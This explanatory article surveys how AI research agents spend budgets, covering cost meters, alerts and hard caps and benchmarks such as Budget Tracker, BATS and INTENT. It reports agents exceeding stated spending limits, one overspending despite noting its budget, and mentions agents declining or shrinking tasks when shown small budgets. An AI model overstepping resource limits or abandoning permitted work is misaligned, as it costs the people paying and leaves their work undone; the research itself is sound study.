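# How AI research agents spend limited budgets, and the risks when their spending is unmetered

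## What is a research agent's budget, and when is its spending unmetered?

An AI research agent is a language model that works on a scientific or technical problem by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research, such as running experiments, and if the system rather than a human picks the next action within that stage. Most of these actions use up money or other limited resources. Search companies charge for queries, cloud companies charge for processors, and a laboratory robot uses up chemicals and hours that someone else wanted. The agent's budget is the amount of each resource that somebody sets aside before the work starts. The agent makes the purchases, and a person or an institution pays for them, often later. Most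 of what researchers know about this spending comes from software and cloud computing, and they know much less about spending in physical laboratories.

### One imagined task and what it uses

Suppose a materials group wants a plastic film that conducts electricity better than the one it has. Someone types the goal into an agent on Thursday evening and goes home. The agent then runs in the loop that Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats.

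A tool call is one request to something outside the model. This agent might search for papers on additives, write a program that predicts conductivity from a recipe, train that program on a rented graphics processor, and send ten recipes to a robot that casts each film and measures it. The model only produces text, so it can't do any of this on its own. The software around it, called the scaffold, picks the tool requests out of that text, runs them, adds the results to the model's next input and keeps the records.

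By the time the group has its ten measurements, the task has used model tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill for input and output text), some paid searches and a few GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor). It has also used instrument time on the robot and wall-clock time, including the hours the agent waited for the robot to come free. It has used samples too, since making each film uses up polymer and additive.

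The budget is what the group set aside, and the cost is what the work used. The two can differ widely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, for agents that answer questions by searching the web. They let a standard agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, make up to 100 searches and 100 page visits for each question in BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that need persistent searching. On average the agent made about 14 searches and fewer than two page visits per question, at a cost of 9.9 cents. Raising the limit from 30 calls to 100 added less than half a search per question.

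### Meter, display, alert and hard limit

When people say that an agent "has a budget", they may mean any of four mechanisms, and only one of them stops anything.

A meter is a record of use that stays current while the work runs, and its quality depends mostly on how short its delay is. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that costs typically reach billing reports within a day but sometimes take longer. Google therefore also keeps a faster estimate for some services, and Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, claims that limits based on it act within minutes for AI services. This speed matters for an agent that can start fifty jobs in an hour, because the agent may finish its work or lose control of its spending long before a next-day figure appears.

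A display shows the agent the meter's reading so that it can take spending into account. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes one such feature, a running countdown of tokens inserted into the model's input. Anthropic calls it a "soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may run past zero if it is in the middle of something. Only the model sees the countdown. The customer's program receives no remaining-budget figure and has to add up the tokens itself, so a display for the agent doesn't necessarily meter spending for the customer. Liu and colleagues tested whether a display leads to better spending, using a plug-in called Budget Tracker.

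An alert notifies a person that spending has passed a set threshold. Customers setting up a budget in Google Cloud must choose between "Alerts only" and "Spend cap enforcement". With "Alerts only", spending continues until someone reads the message and responds, which may be slow at night.

A system outside the model enforces a hard limit by refusing or stopping work that would exceed it. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes such a limit for agents that run on the company's servers. The platform keeps a running total of the session's cost at list prices and checks it before every request to the model. Once the total reaches the cap, the session pauses with its files intact. Requests already under way still finish, so the total can exceed the cap by up to one request for each thread of work running in parallel in the session.

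*Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial (Avilla, 2026), describes an agent overshooting its cap. Avilla gave a market-research agent a deliberately low cap of 10 cents and told it to keep researching until it was confident. It paused at 12 cents, after eleven tool calls and about 14 seconds, before writing any of its brief. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83. The two-cent overshoot is trivial in itself, but it is 20% of the cap, and the same margin would matter more with several threads running or with requests that cost dollars each.

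Hard limits also leave some spending uncovered. Google's spend caps, which Nambi announced as a public preview in July 2026, each cover one service in one project, and only four services qualify. The caps pause new requests, but resources such as rented machines and storage keep running at the customer's expense. Anthropic charges for model tokens, web searches ($10 per thousand) and the session's running time (8 cents an hour), but Avilla describes its cap as counting only token costs. The difference would matter to someone whose agent searches heavily. Whether the cap counts only tokens or all three charges, it would not cover a processor rented from another company or the film robot.

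Spending is unmetered when no timely record tracks it, or when the record triggers no action before the money or material is gone. For example, a robot might use up a bottle of additive that nobody checks until the monthly stock-take. Spending is also unmetered when a live dashboard tracks it to the cent but nobody watches the dashboard and no limit is set. A project can meter one resource and not another. If the film group only sets a session cap on the agent, it has excellent control over the model's token use but no control over the robot.

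### The budget problem in symbols

Liu and colleagues write the agent's problem as a constrained optimisation. The agent has *K* tools. For each question *x* it may call tool *i* at most *b*ᵢ times. Write π for the agent's whole way of working, *c*ᵢ(*x*; π) for the number of calls it really makes to tool *i*, ŷ(*x*) for its answer and *y*(*x*) for the correct one. The task is then to choose π so as to

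> maximise E[ 1{ŷ(*x*) = *y*(*x*)} ]
>
> subject to *c*ᵢ(*x*; π) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every tool *i* and every question *x*.

The term 1{…} equals one when the answer is right and zero when it is wrong, so its average E over all questions is the agent's expected accuracy. The constraint applies to each question separately, so an agent cannot exceed its budget on a hard question and make up for it on an easy one. It also applies to each tool separately, so an agent cannot exchange unused page visits for extra searches.

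Liu and colleagues limit tool calls rather than tokens because calls determine how much outside information the agent can reach, and because it is often impractical to set a sensible token limit in advance for a task with many steps. That seems reasonable for web search. The objective is harder to apply elsewhere. The film group has no answer key, so it would have to replace accuracy with another measure, perhaps the measured conductivity of the best film. Open-ended research is harder still. Ding and colleagues argue that reviewers lack the evidence needed to check many claims by current research agents, and nobody can judge whether a run was worth its price without knowing whether it succeeded.

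To compare agents after the fact, Liu and colleagues convert everything into money. With *P*ᵢ as the price of one call to tool *i*, the unified cost of a question is

> *C*(*x*; π) = token cost + Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*x*; π) · *P*ᵢ

that is, the token bill plus, for each tool, the number of calls times the price per call. The two parts tend to rise together, since the model has to read whatever each call brings back. The formula does its work once the run is over, and nothing in it restrains an agent.

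Here is the film task under the formula. All the figures are invented.

| Resource | Amount used | Price | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | tokens | as billed | $12 | 7% |
| Graphics processor | 3 GPU-hours | $2 per hour | $6 | 4% |
| Instrument | 10 runs | $15 per run | $150 | 89% |
| Total | | | $168 | 100% |

The film agent spends about 93% of its money outside the model, whereas the web-search agents spend most of theirs on tokens. Liu and colleagues charged a tenth of a cent for each search or page visit, so the roughly 16 calls behind that 9.9-cent question cost about 1.6 cents, and tokens make up the rest. A cap on model spending would therefore cover most of the search agent's costs but very little of the film agent's. Halving the film agent's reasoning would save $6, while skipping one badly chosen film would save $15, so the agent can probably afford to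 think for longer before each run.

The table also departs slightly from the formula by counting processor time in hours, where the formula counts calls. This is necessary because one tool call can launch a training job that runs for twenty minutes or all weekend, and a flat price per call would treat the two alike. Liu and colleagues could use a flat rate because they set it as an average over all their experiments, and searches cost fairly similar amounts. A limit on the number of calls limits the total cost only if the cost of each call is also capped.

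### What a single total hides

One resource often can't replace another, though adding them all up in dollars suggests that it can. Say the film group has the robot until six o'clock on Friday and enough polymer for twelve films. The agent takes too long reading the literature and has measured only four films when the slot ends. It has spent $78 of the planned $168, and the remaining $90 would pay for the six runs it missed, but another group now has the robot. Or the agent sets the wrong temperature and spoils the whole batch of polymer in an hour, so it has no material left to test, though it may still have plenty of money.

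The constrained version handles this better than the sum because it keeps a separate limit for each resource. The group could add limits for elapsed hours and films, and treat the dollar total as a summary for whoever pays the bill.

Even dollars are an imprecise measure of an agent's spending. Anthropic measures its cap against public list prices, so a customer with a negotiated discount reaches the cap before spending that much, and Google Cloud typically enforces its caps on estimates that leave out discounts and credits. Ding and colleagues add that listed model prices differ by more than a factor of ten between providers, and that a method that costs little in dollars may use a lot of energy. The order in which two agents rank can depend on the unit used to measure their spending.

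### Three ways to fail

Overspending is the failure that gets attention, and it does happen. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reports 63 confirmed overruns, collected from the public issue trackers of agent software projects.

Agents also stop too early, though people complain less about this because the bill is small. The search agent that left about 86 of its 100 searches unused answered only 12.6% of the questions correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agent judging its answer good enough, or its search stuck, without information about its remaining budget. Leaving budget unused is fine if more searching would have found nothing. Too small a budget can also make agents stop early. Anthropic warns that a model shown a clearly insufficient countdown, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours, may decline the task, reduce its scope or stop with a partial result.

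The remaining failure is spending about the right amount on the wrong things. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment by Tripathy and colleagues (2025) on four agent frameworks that used small language models to fix software issues. The framework that used the most energy consumed roughly nine times as much as the one that used the least. Almost none of the issues got fixed, and most of the energy went into unproductive reasoning loops. A cap would have reduced energy use without fixing any more issues. The film agent could similarly waste its $168 measuring ten recipes that barely differ from one another, even if it finished on time, stayed under every limit and had nothing unusual in its accounts.

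## Do agents stay within a budget they have been told about?

Agents often exceed a budget they have been told about, at least when only the prompt enforces it. The most direct evidence comes from *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) by Liu, Tian and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Budget Tracker. They told agents the budget for the task and the price of every tool, and reported the remaining budget after each call. Agents still overspent on 32.8% of tasks when running on GPT-4.1 mini and on 12.4% when running on GPT-5 nano. Both are small OpenAI models from 2025, so the rates for the strongest current models could be quite different.

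### Putting prices on StableToolBench

In StableToolBench, an agent answers a request by calling real online services, such as a source of company accounts, and stored replies replace services that fail. The benchmark has no prices, so Liu, Tian and colleagues added them. For each of its 765 test requests, a retrieval program picked 20 related tools, and each tool got a random price between 5 and 50 credits. The budget for every request was 50 credits, enough for about two calls at the average price of 27.5, or several calls to cheaper tools. An answer that cost more than the budget counted as a failure, regardless of its quality.

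The table compares four arrangements. Each cell gives the figure for GPT-4.1 mini and then the one for GPT-5 nano.

| Arrangement | Tasks over budget | Tasks solved within budget | Average spending (credits) | Tokens used (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent told nothing about cost | 65.5% / 75.3% | 19.1% / 18.1% | 102.1 / 145.8 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Agent told prices and running total | 32.8% / 12.4% | 30.9% / 48.5% | 43.4 / 38.1 | 0.56 / 0.76 |
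| Tree search that drops unaffordable calls | 0% / 0% | 44.9% / 57.2% | 35.2 / 35.6 | 1.14 / 1.08 |
| INTENT | 0% / 0% | 63.8% / 76.0% | 24.9 / 29.2 | 1.70 / 2.40 |

Telling the agents about cost cut their average spending by more than half, to below the limit for both models. But the limit applied to each task separately, and even with an average of 43 credits, a third of the tasks could have gone over 50.

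Liu, Tian and colleagues blame the overruns on repeated retries and unproductive exploration. A report after each call shows the agent its remaining budget, but not how much of it the rest of the plan will use or whether a call that has just failed will work on the next attempt.

In one published transcript, a user asks for Google's quarterly cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent writes that it must be mindful of its 50-credit budget, then spends 38 credits on the cash flow data. It then writes that it will use its remaining 12 credits to fetch the balance sheet, which costs 23. It ends 11 credits over budget, without the ratios. Spending 38 credits on the first of four items was poor planning. The second purchase was a simpler mistake, because the agent could have avoided it by comparing two numbers already in its input.

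GPT-5 nano, which reasons at length before acting, broke the budget less often. Liu, Tian and colleagues say that the more advanced reasoning models manage this only by becoming too conservative, but their averages give that explanation little support. With prices in its prompt, GPT-5 nano spent 38.1 credits per task on average, more than it spent under INTENT, and solved far fewer tasks. It seems to have used its credits poorly rather than spent too cautiously.

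### How INTENT checks a plan before paying

INTENT, the method that Liu, Tian and colleagues propose, leaves the agent's model unchanged and puts a checking program between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a call, the program holds it back and simulates the rest of the task. A small language model, trained on records of past tool calls, generates a fake reply that always contains what the agent was looking for. The agent chooses its next call based on that reply, and the simulation continues until the agent would give its answer. The result is the agent's plan, the list of calls it would make if everything worked.

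The program then prices the plan. Real calls often fail, so a second small model estimates, for each planned call *k*, the probability *ρ*ₖ that the call will achieve the purpose the agent gave for it. Suppose the agent retries until it succeeds, with the same chance each time. It will then need 1/*ρ*ₖ attempts on average, and a call priced at *c*ₖ has an expected cost of *c*ₖ/*ρ*ₖ. With *B* for the credits left and *c* for the price of the call now proposed, the call goes ahead if

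> *c* ≤ *B*  and  γ · Σₖ *c*ₖ/*ρ*ₖ ≤ *B*.

The sum covers every call in the plan, including the proposed one. The number γ sets how strict the program's check is. It was 0.5 in the main experiments, so a plan could pass with an expected cost of up to twice the credits left. The formula tends to overstate the cost, though, because it assumes that the agent learns nothing from a failed attempt.

If either condition fails, the program blocks the call and shows the agent the predicted calls with their prices and chances of success. In the Google example, the 38-credit call had an estimated 35% chance of working, which made its expected cost about 109 credits. The income statement added another 11. Half of the total, about 60 credits, was more than the budget, so the program blocked the call. It also blocked the agent's second choice, a 7-credit source with a 2% chance of working. The program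 allowed the third choice, which cost 9 credits. Two more purchases, at 11 and 23 credits, brought the agent's spending to 43.

Some shortcuts reduce the checking. The program skips the simulation while the agent follows a plan that has already passed. If the agent immediately proposes a blocked call again, the program treats the call as necessary and allows it despite the forecast, as long as enough credits remain.

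INTENT never exceeded the budget because the first condition blocks any call that costs more than remains. The tree search in the table also drops unaffordable calls and had no overruns, so INTENT's planning has to be judged on the tasks it solved. With GPT-4.1 mini, INTENT solved 63.8%, compared with 44.9% for the tree search. Looking ahead accounts for little of this gain. When Liu, Tian and colleagues removed the simulated future and checked only the proposed call, with its price adjusted for the chance of failure, the agent still solved 60.2%. Most of the benefit over simple blocking probably comes from estimating which tools are likely to fail.

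The 50 credits don't include the cost of planning. INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the agent that was only told the prices, and took roughly two to three times as long on the tasks. Whether INTENT saves money overall depends on what the tools cost. The film group from the last section would spend perhaps $24 more on tokens, but would more than recover that by avoiding two wasted films at $15 each. A web-search agent, which already spends most of its money on tokens, would probably lose money. INTENT also needs records to learn how often each tool works. A few thousand were enough for strong results here, but a laboratory with a new robot may not have that many.

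### More searches than the budget allows

A research agent usually has to spread one budget over many decisions. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *To Call or Not to Call*. They gave models 500 requests from real chat logs, each asking for a description of an entity, such as a person or a product. A model could answer each request from memory or search the web first. The budget for all 500 was an imaginary $10,000, and the researchers varied the price of a search so that the budget covered searches for 1% to 100% of the requests.

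Before every request, the prompt gave the price, the total budget, and the number of requests answered and searches made so far. One version of the prompt also gave the number of searches left, while in the other the model had to work that out.

Most of the six open models searched less as the price rose, but they still exceeded the budget, even when the prompt stated how many searches were left. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the limit, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Mistral 3.1 barely responded to the price. Gemma 3 and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B often went over the limit even at prices above $50, where the budget covered fewer than 200 searches. When the models had to calculate how many searches remained, none of the six controlled how much it searched.

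The prompt's wording may have contributed to the overruns. It stated the budget as background and then listed rules, such as using a tool only when outside information is necessary. No rule required the model to stop when the budget ran out, and nothing happened when it did. A model that needed a search and had no money left could follow every rule and still overspend. A firmer instruction might well have reduced the overruns, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

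Wu and colleagues also examined whether the models used their searches where searching helped most. They measured this with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which adds up the values of the items in a ranked list, giving more weight to those near the top, and divides by the total for the best possible order. A perfect ranking scores 1. Here the items were searches, and each one's value was its rank by how much it improved the accuracy of the answer. The models' choices agreed only weakly with the ideal order. On the tightest budgets some models identified the most valuable search, but the score fell sharply as the number of permitted searches rose.

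That comparison is harsher than a real agent would face, because the ideal order was worked out in hindsight by running every request with and without a search. The model had to decide on each request as it arrived, without knowing what would come later, so even a very good allocator would score below 1. The result still matters because unneeded searches wasted money and also made some answers worse. Among the requests that GPT-OSS-120B answered well from memory, a forced search made 32% of the answers less accurate. Asked about "Sky Blue", it first gave a fully accurate paragraph on the colour. After a search, it wrote about football clubs, and its accuracy score fell to 0.58.

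A model's internal activations may contain information about when it needs help that its decisions don't reflect. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on each open model's activations to predict which requests the model would answer badly without help. For most models, the classifier predicted this more accurately than the model's own stated judgement. When the classifier chose which 40% of requests got a search, Gemma 3's accuracy score rose from 0.67 to 0.71. Part of the gain may come from an unequal comparison, because the classifier ranked all the requests, while the model's own searches counted in order of arrival until the budget ran out.

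### Coloured balls and Python scripts

An agent can stay within its budget and still spend it badly. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) made overspending impossible and tested how well agents spend a fixed allowance when deciding whether to build a reusable tool. Writing a script takes effort now and saves effort later only if similar tasks come up again, so an agent that can write a limited number of scripts should write them for the kinds of task that recur.

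In each session, the agent sees 60 items of eight types, one at a time. It can commit to at most three types. After committing to a type, it earns a point for the current item and for every later item of that type. Three of the types are common and together make up about 85% of the items. The other five are rare, and at least one of the first three items is always of a rare type. The agent knows that there are eight types but not which ones are common. Its best strategy on these sequences is to skip the first item of each type and commit when that type appears again.

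Wang and Xu used a paired design. They presented the same 24 sequences in four ways, so a model faces the same order of common and rare types each time and only the presentation changes. In the abstract version, the items are coloured balls that the agent may keep or pass. In the second version, they are numerical problems, and the agent claims a type without writing any code. The third version requires a script with each claim, but whether the script works doesn't affect the score. In the last version, the agent has to write working scripts and run them. The table shows the share of each model's commitments that it made the first time a type appeared.

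| Model | Coloured balls | Problems, no code | Code required, not checked | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

The models mostly waited when the task used coloured balls. Opus wrote in one session, "Still gathering information; too early to commit a keep." When the task used scripts, Opus began a session by writing, "I'll write a script for this bit-manipulation problem type", and considered its allowance only when little was left. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol made this change as soon as a claim required code. Wang and Xu suspect that training on streams of unrelated coding problems, where a script has no use after the problem is solved, teaches models to attend only to the current problem, but they didn't test this.

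The change in behaviour is large and hard to explain away, since each model had shown on the same sequences that it could wait. But it lowered scores less than the percentages suggest. An agent that knew nothing about how the sequences were built would expect about 37.0 points from waiting for a second appearance and 36.7 from committing at the first. Waiting scores much higher here, 43.0 points against 34.6, because Wang and Xu made a few types very common and guaranteed that a rare one appeared early. Even so, Haiku's average score fell by only about an eighth, from 37.5 points with coloured balls to 32.7 when it had to supply code, while its first-sight rate more than tripled. Perfect hindsight would have given 49.7. GPT-5.4-mini's figure of 88% is also based on few decisions, because it wrote no script in 13 of the 24 sessions.

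The models' skill in the abstract version is also limited. A further test on Haiku attached a stated charge to each commitment. At a charge of 24 points, almost no type could earn back the charge, so the best policy was to commit to almost nothing. When Haiku had to supply code, it kept committing at first sight regardless of the charge. With coloured balls, it waited longer as the charge rose but still committed in every session. With an allowance of five commitments, it finished an average of 61.8 points below zero with coloured balls, compared with 68.5 below with code.

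Wang and Xu then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open model that committed too early even with coloured balls, rewarding it for points in that version of the game. Its first-sight rate fell from 74% to 6%, and the new habit carried over when coins in a treasure chest or arrows in a quiver replaced the balls. When the items were numerical problems, however, the trained model's first-sight rate was statistically indistinguishable from the untrained model's, even though it still didn't have to write any code. Its score on the problems was no better, at 34.8% of the hindsight optimum against 49.2% before training. With code required, the score fell from 61.2% before training to 41.7% after, which Wang and Xu attribute to the model's trouble producing code in the required form rather than to its timing.

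This was one attempt on one fairly small model, and a better training scheme might transfer. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that budget awareness can be trained. The AllocBench result is a reason to test such training on the agent's actual work, because a model that has learned to ration balls may not ration scripts. Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide whether a tool is worth building and another build it. That seems sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it works on their benchmark.

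### From short tests to research runs

These tasks involve a few purchases or one repeated choice, at fixed prices that the agent sees before it buys. None of them is research, where an agent often learns what a training job costs only after the job has run. A longer run might make it easier for an agent to recover from one expensive mistake, since few research budgets cover only two average purchases. But it also gives failed attempts more time to accumulate.

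The artificial prices could also distort behaviour. In the StableToolBench experiment, a 45-credit tool was no more likely to be good than a 6-credit one. In a laboratory, the more expensive instrument usually gives the better measurement, so an agent that treats price as a sign of quality would do worse in the experiment because of a habit that is often reasonable elsewhere. The budgets were imaginary too, so nobody lost real money.

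The overrun rates are therefore poor forecasts for research runs, and they vary widely between benchmarks. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini went over budget on 74% and 99%, respectively, of a group of inexpensive question-answering tasks because they explored too much. GPT-5.4 kept its costs low on these tasks by guessing from its existing knowledge, but got only 25% right under lenient marking. Across the whole set of tool-using tasks, it had the lowest average cost of the agents tested but the highest cost per success.

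The narrower conclusion that people shouldn't rely on a budget in the prompt to limit spending does seem to carry over. Agents in the StableToolBench experiment spent less with prices and feedback, and most of the open models searched less when searches cost more, but neither group reliably stayed within its limit. I expect longer research tasks to make staying within budget harder, though these experiments can't confirm it.

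### Inability or indifference

An agent may exceed its budget because it can't plan within it. It might lose count of what it has spent or fail to foresee what the rest of its plan will cost. Another agent may be able to do both and still overspend because the limit has little influence on its choices. Better forecasts and clearer balances should help the first agent but would do little for the second.

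Some of the evidence clearly suggests that agents overspend because they can't predict how much budget they will need. Lin and colleagues asked five frontier agents to predict, at each step, a range for the budget they still needed, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. The agents were too optimistic, and their skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with their skill at the predictions (about 0.35). An agent that underestimates how much it still needs will overspend even if it is trying hard not to.

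Wu and colleagues used two prompts, and the models showed more restraint when the prompt stated how many searches were left. That prompt removed the need for arithmetic, so some of the overspending came from losing count. The rest must have had another cause, perhaps indifference or a prompt that never told the models to stop. It is equally unclear why the agent bought a 23-credit balance sheet with 12 credits left. It mentioned the budget before both purchases and wrote "Oops!" after the second, which reads like a slip, but a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced its choice.

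AllocBench can show whether a model lacks a skill or has it but doesn't use it. The four commercial models were able to wait but didn't when the task involved code, while the untrained Qwen model committed early in every version. AllocBench can't show whether a model would ignore a limit, because models can't exceed the one it sets.

A direct test would be to ask the agent, just before each purchase, whether the purchase would exceed the limit, and then let it choose whether to buy. An agent that correctly predicted it would overspend and bought anyway would be showing indifference to the limit, especially if the prompt had plainly forbidden overspending. None of these experiments combines those elements. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) comes close to the part where the agent is free to choose. It asked agents to turn their own abilities into reusable programs that take few resources to run, all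 within a token budget. It then repeated the runs that had hit the limit, still stating the budget but disabling the automatic cut-off. Some agents produced much better work when they could continue, which suggests that they had paced themselves badly the first time. Most of the weak results stayed weak, for reasons largely unrelated to the budget.

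## Does showing an agent its remaining budget make it spend better?

Showing an agent its remaining budget often improves its results, but it doesn't reliably reduce its spending, and part of the improvement may come from adding any text to the prompt. The main evidence for showing the budget comes from Liu and colleagues' 2025 tests of a plug-in called Budget Tracker. The main evidence against it is a placebo-controlled experiment from 2026, in which a sentence about the budget helped a coding agent no more than an unrelated sentence did.

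### What the Budget Tracker adds

Liu and colleagues built the tracker because an agent that wasn't shown its remaining budget left most of a large budget unused. Raising this agent's limit on BrowseComp from 10 to 100 calls per tool increased its accuracy by only 2.3 points. With a limit of 50 searches, it reached the limit on 0.8% of the questions. An agent using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash searched about twice as much, but still reached a limit of 100 on only 2.6% of them.

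After every tool result, the tracker inserts a short note listing how many calls the agent has used and has left for each tool, with a reminder to make the best use of them. The opening prompt also contains spending advice. While at least 70% of the budget remains, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open two or three promising pages. Between 30% and 70%, it should narrow its queries. Below 30%, it should send one focused query to check a single fact. Below 10%, it should avoid the depleted tool and may answer "None".

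The plain agent received neither the count nor the advice, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues report no test of the count alone.

With 100 calls per tool, the tracker improved accuracy for all three models on all three search benchmarks. The nine gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. On BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 12.6% to 14.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 12.2% to 14.0%. Some gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but nine gains out of nine would be unlikely by chance.

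### What the 31% saving compares

Liu and colleagues report that the tracker cut costs by 31.3% at similar accuracy. The table gives their figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp. The last column is the cost per question divided by the accuracy.

| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Accuracy | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
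| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Plain | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

The saving comes from comparing the agent with the tracker at a limit of 10 to the plain agent at a limit of 100. It is a real saving for someone who would otherwise have raised the limit to get the same accuracy. When both had a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker cost about 31% more than the plain one. It opened nearly twice as many pages and answered 2.5 more questions per hundred correctly, at about 64 cents for each extra correct answer. The tracker therefore made the agent use more of a small allowance, at close to the same price per correct answer.

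Liu and colleagues later tried the tracker outside web search. On 114 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, with 10 tool calls allowed, it raised the average success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 47.8% to 55.5%. The agent made fewer calls (5.4 instead of 6.3), but each task cost slightly more because it used more tokens.

The largest gain came on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash Preview. At a limit of 50 calls, the share of issues it fixed rose from 36.8% to 55.4% at almost the same cost. At a limit of 70, the share rose from 63.0% to 70.0%, with an 8% increase in cost. The plain agent averaged 46 calls at the limit of 50, so many of its runs probably reached the limit before it had submitted a fix. An agent that can see how close the limit is can submit in time, which is a useful skill but a simpler one than choosing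 which calls are worth making. This would also explain why the gain was smaller at the looser limit.

### BATS

BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), also by Liu and colleagues, adds a planning and checking procedure to the tracker. An invented example is a question that asks for a film director who was born in a port town in the 1930s, trained as an engineer and once lost a festival prize by one vote. The agent first sorts the clues into two kinds. Exploration clues, such as the birthplace and the training, are broad enough to produce candidates. Verification clues, such as the lost vote, are narrow and can confirm or rule out a candidate. The agent starts with the exploration clues because searching for a narrow detail can use up the budget and find nothing.

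The agent then writes its plan as a branching checklist, with a branch for each candidate or alternative route. It marks every step as pending, done, failed or partly done, and notes how many searches and page visits the step took. Failed steps stay on the list so that the agent doesn't repeat them. The agent adds or drops branches according to how much budget remains.

When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt has the model check it against each clue, marking the clue as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. The model then makes one of three decisions:

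- If the answer satisfies every clue, the model accepts it and stops that attempt.
- If a few clues remain open, the approach looks sound and enough budget is left, the model continues on the same path.
- If a clue contradicts the answer, or too little budget is left to repair the attempt, the model pivots to a different approach.

BATS replaces the full record with a summary of what worked and what failed, which keeps the model's input short. After accepting an answer, it starts a fresh attempt with the remaining budget and repeats this until one of the budgets runs out. A model then picks the best of the accepted answers.

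With a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS on Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent. It scored 46.0% against the plain agent's 31.5% on a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and 27.0% against 20.5% on HLE-Search, a set of 200 difficult questions. But BATS made about 87 searches and opened about 14 pages per BrowseComp question, which cost roughly $1.10, eleven times as much as the plain agent. Each correct answer cost about $4.50 with BATS and 79 cents with the plain agent.

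Most of that money went unspent before, so a fairer comparison is with an agent that also spends it. Liu and colleagues ran the plain agent repeatedly on each question and took the most common answer. On the Chinese questions, the first answer that BATS accepted was right more than 37% of the time, at about 23 cents a question. The repeated runs needed more than 50 cents a question to match that. BATS seems to use a large budget better than repetition does, but it doesn't spend less than the plain agent.

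Liu and colleagues also tested BATS with parts removed. A version that had both planning and verification but stopped at its first accepted answer scored 18.7% on BrowseComp. It scored 17.0% without planning, 15.4% without verification, and 14.6% without either, the same as the tracker alone. Continuing with new attempts after an accepted answer added more than either module, raising the score from 18.7% to 24.6%. None of these tests kept planning and verification but hid the budget, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the budget figures.

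### Putting the budget into the search rule

When an agent is shown its remaining budget, the model still has to decide what to do with the number. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Budget-Aware Value Tree Search, which instead builds the remaining budget into the program that directs the search.

The program keeps a tree of partly completed lines of inquiry and gives each one a value between 0.1 and 1 that estimates how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. At each step, the program picks one line and the model takes one action on it, usually a search. The same model, prompted to act as a strict critic, then estimates how much the result raised or lowered the value. Li and colleagues ask for the change instead of a new score because models tend to rate their own work too highly. If the value rose, the model goes deeper, and it answers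 once the value reaches 0.8. Otherwise, the program tells the model to try something different from that point.

The remaining budget affects which line the program picks. Write *V*ᵢ for the value of line *i* and *r* for the share of the budget that is left. The program limits tool calls and output tokens together, and *r* is the share of whichever is running out faster. The probability of picking line *i* is

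> *P*(*i*) = *V*ᵢ^(1/*r*) / Σⱼ *V*ⱼ^(1/*r*)

Suppose the agent has 10 calls and two lines of inquiry, with values of 0.6 and 0.3. At the start, *r* is 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.3, and the program picks the stronger line 67% of the time. With five calls left, the exponent is 2, the weights are 0.36 and 0.09, and the program picks the stronger line 80% of the time. With two calls left, the exponent is 5, the stronger line has 32 times the weight of the weaker one, and the program picks it 97% of the time. Early on, the agent has enough calls left to find out whether its estimate of the weaker line was wrong. If the calls run out or the remaining tokens fall to a fifth of the limit without an answer, the program makes the model answer from the best line it has.

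Li and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. They again compared it with running the agent repeatedly and taking the majority answer, under the same limits. On GPT-OSS-20B with five tool calls, the tree search matched the correct answer exactly on 33.8% of questions, compared with 19.4% for repeated runs. Repeated runs with 20 calls reached only 33.4%. On Qwen3-30B, the tree search scored 38.6% with five calls, while repeated runs scored 28.9% with five calls and 29.3% with 20.

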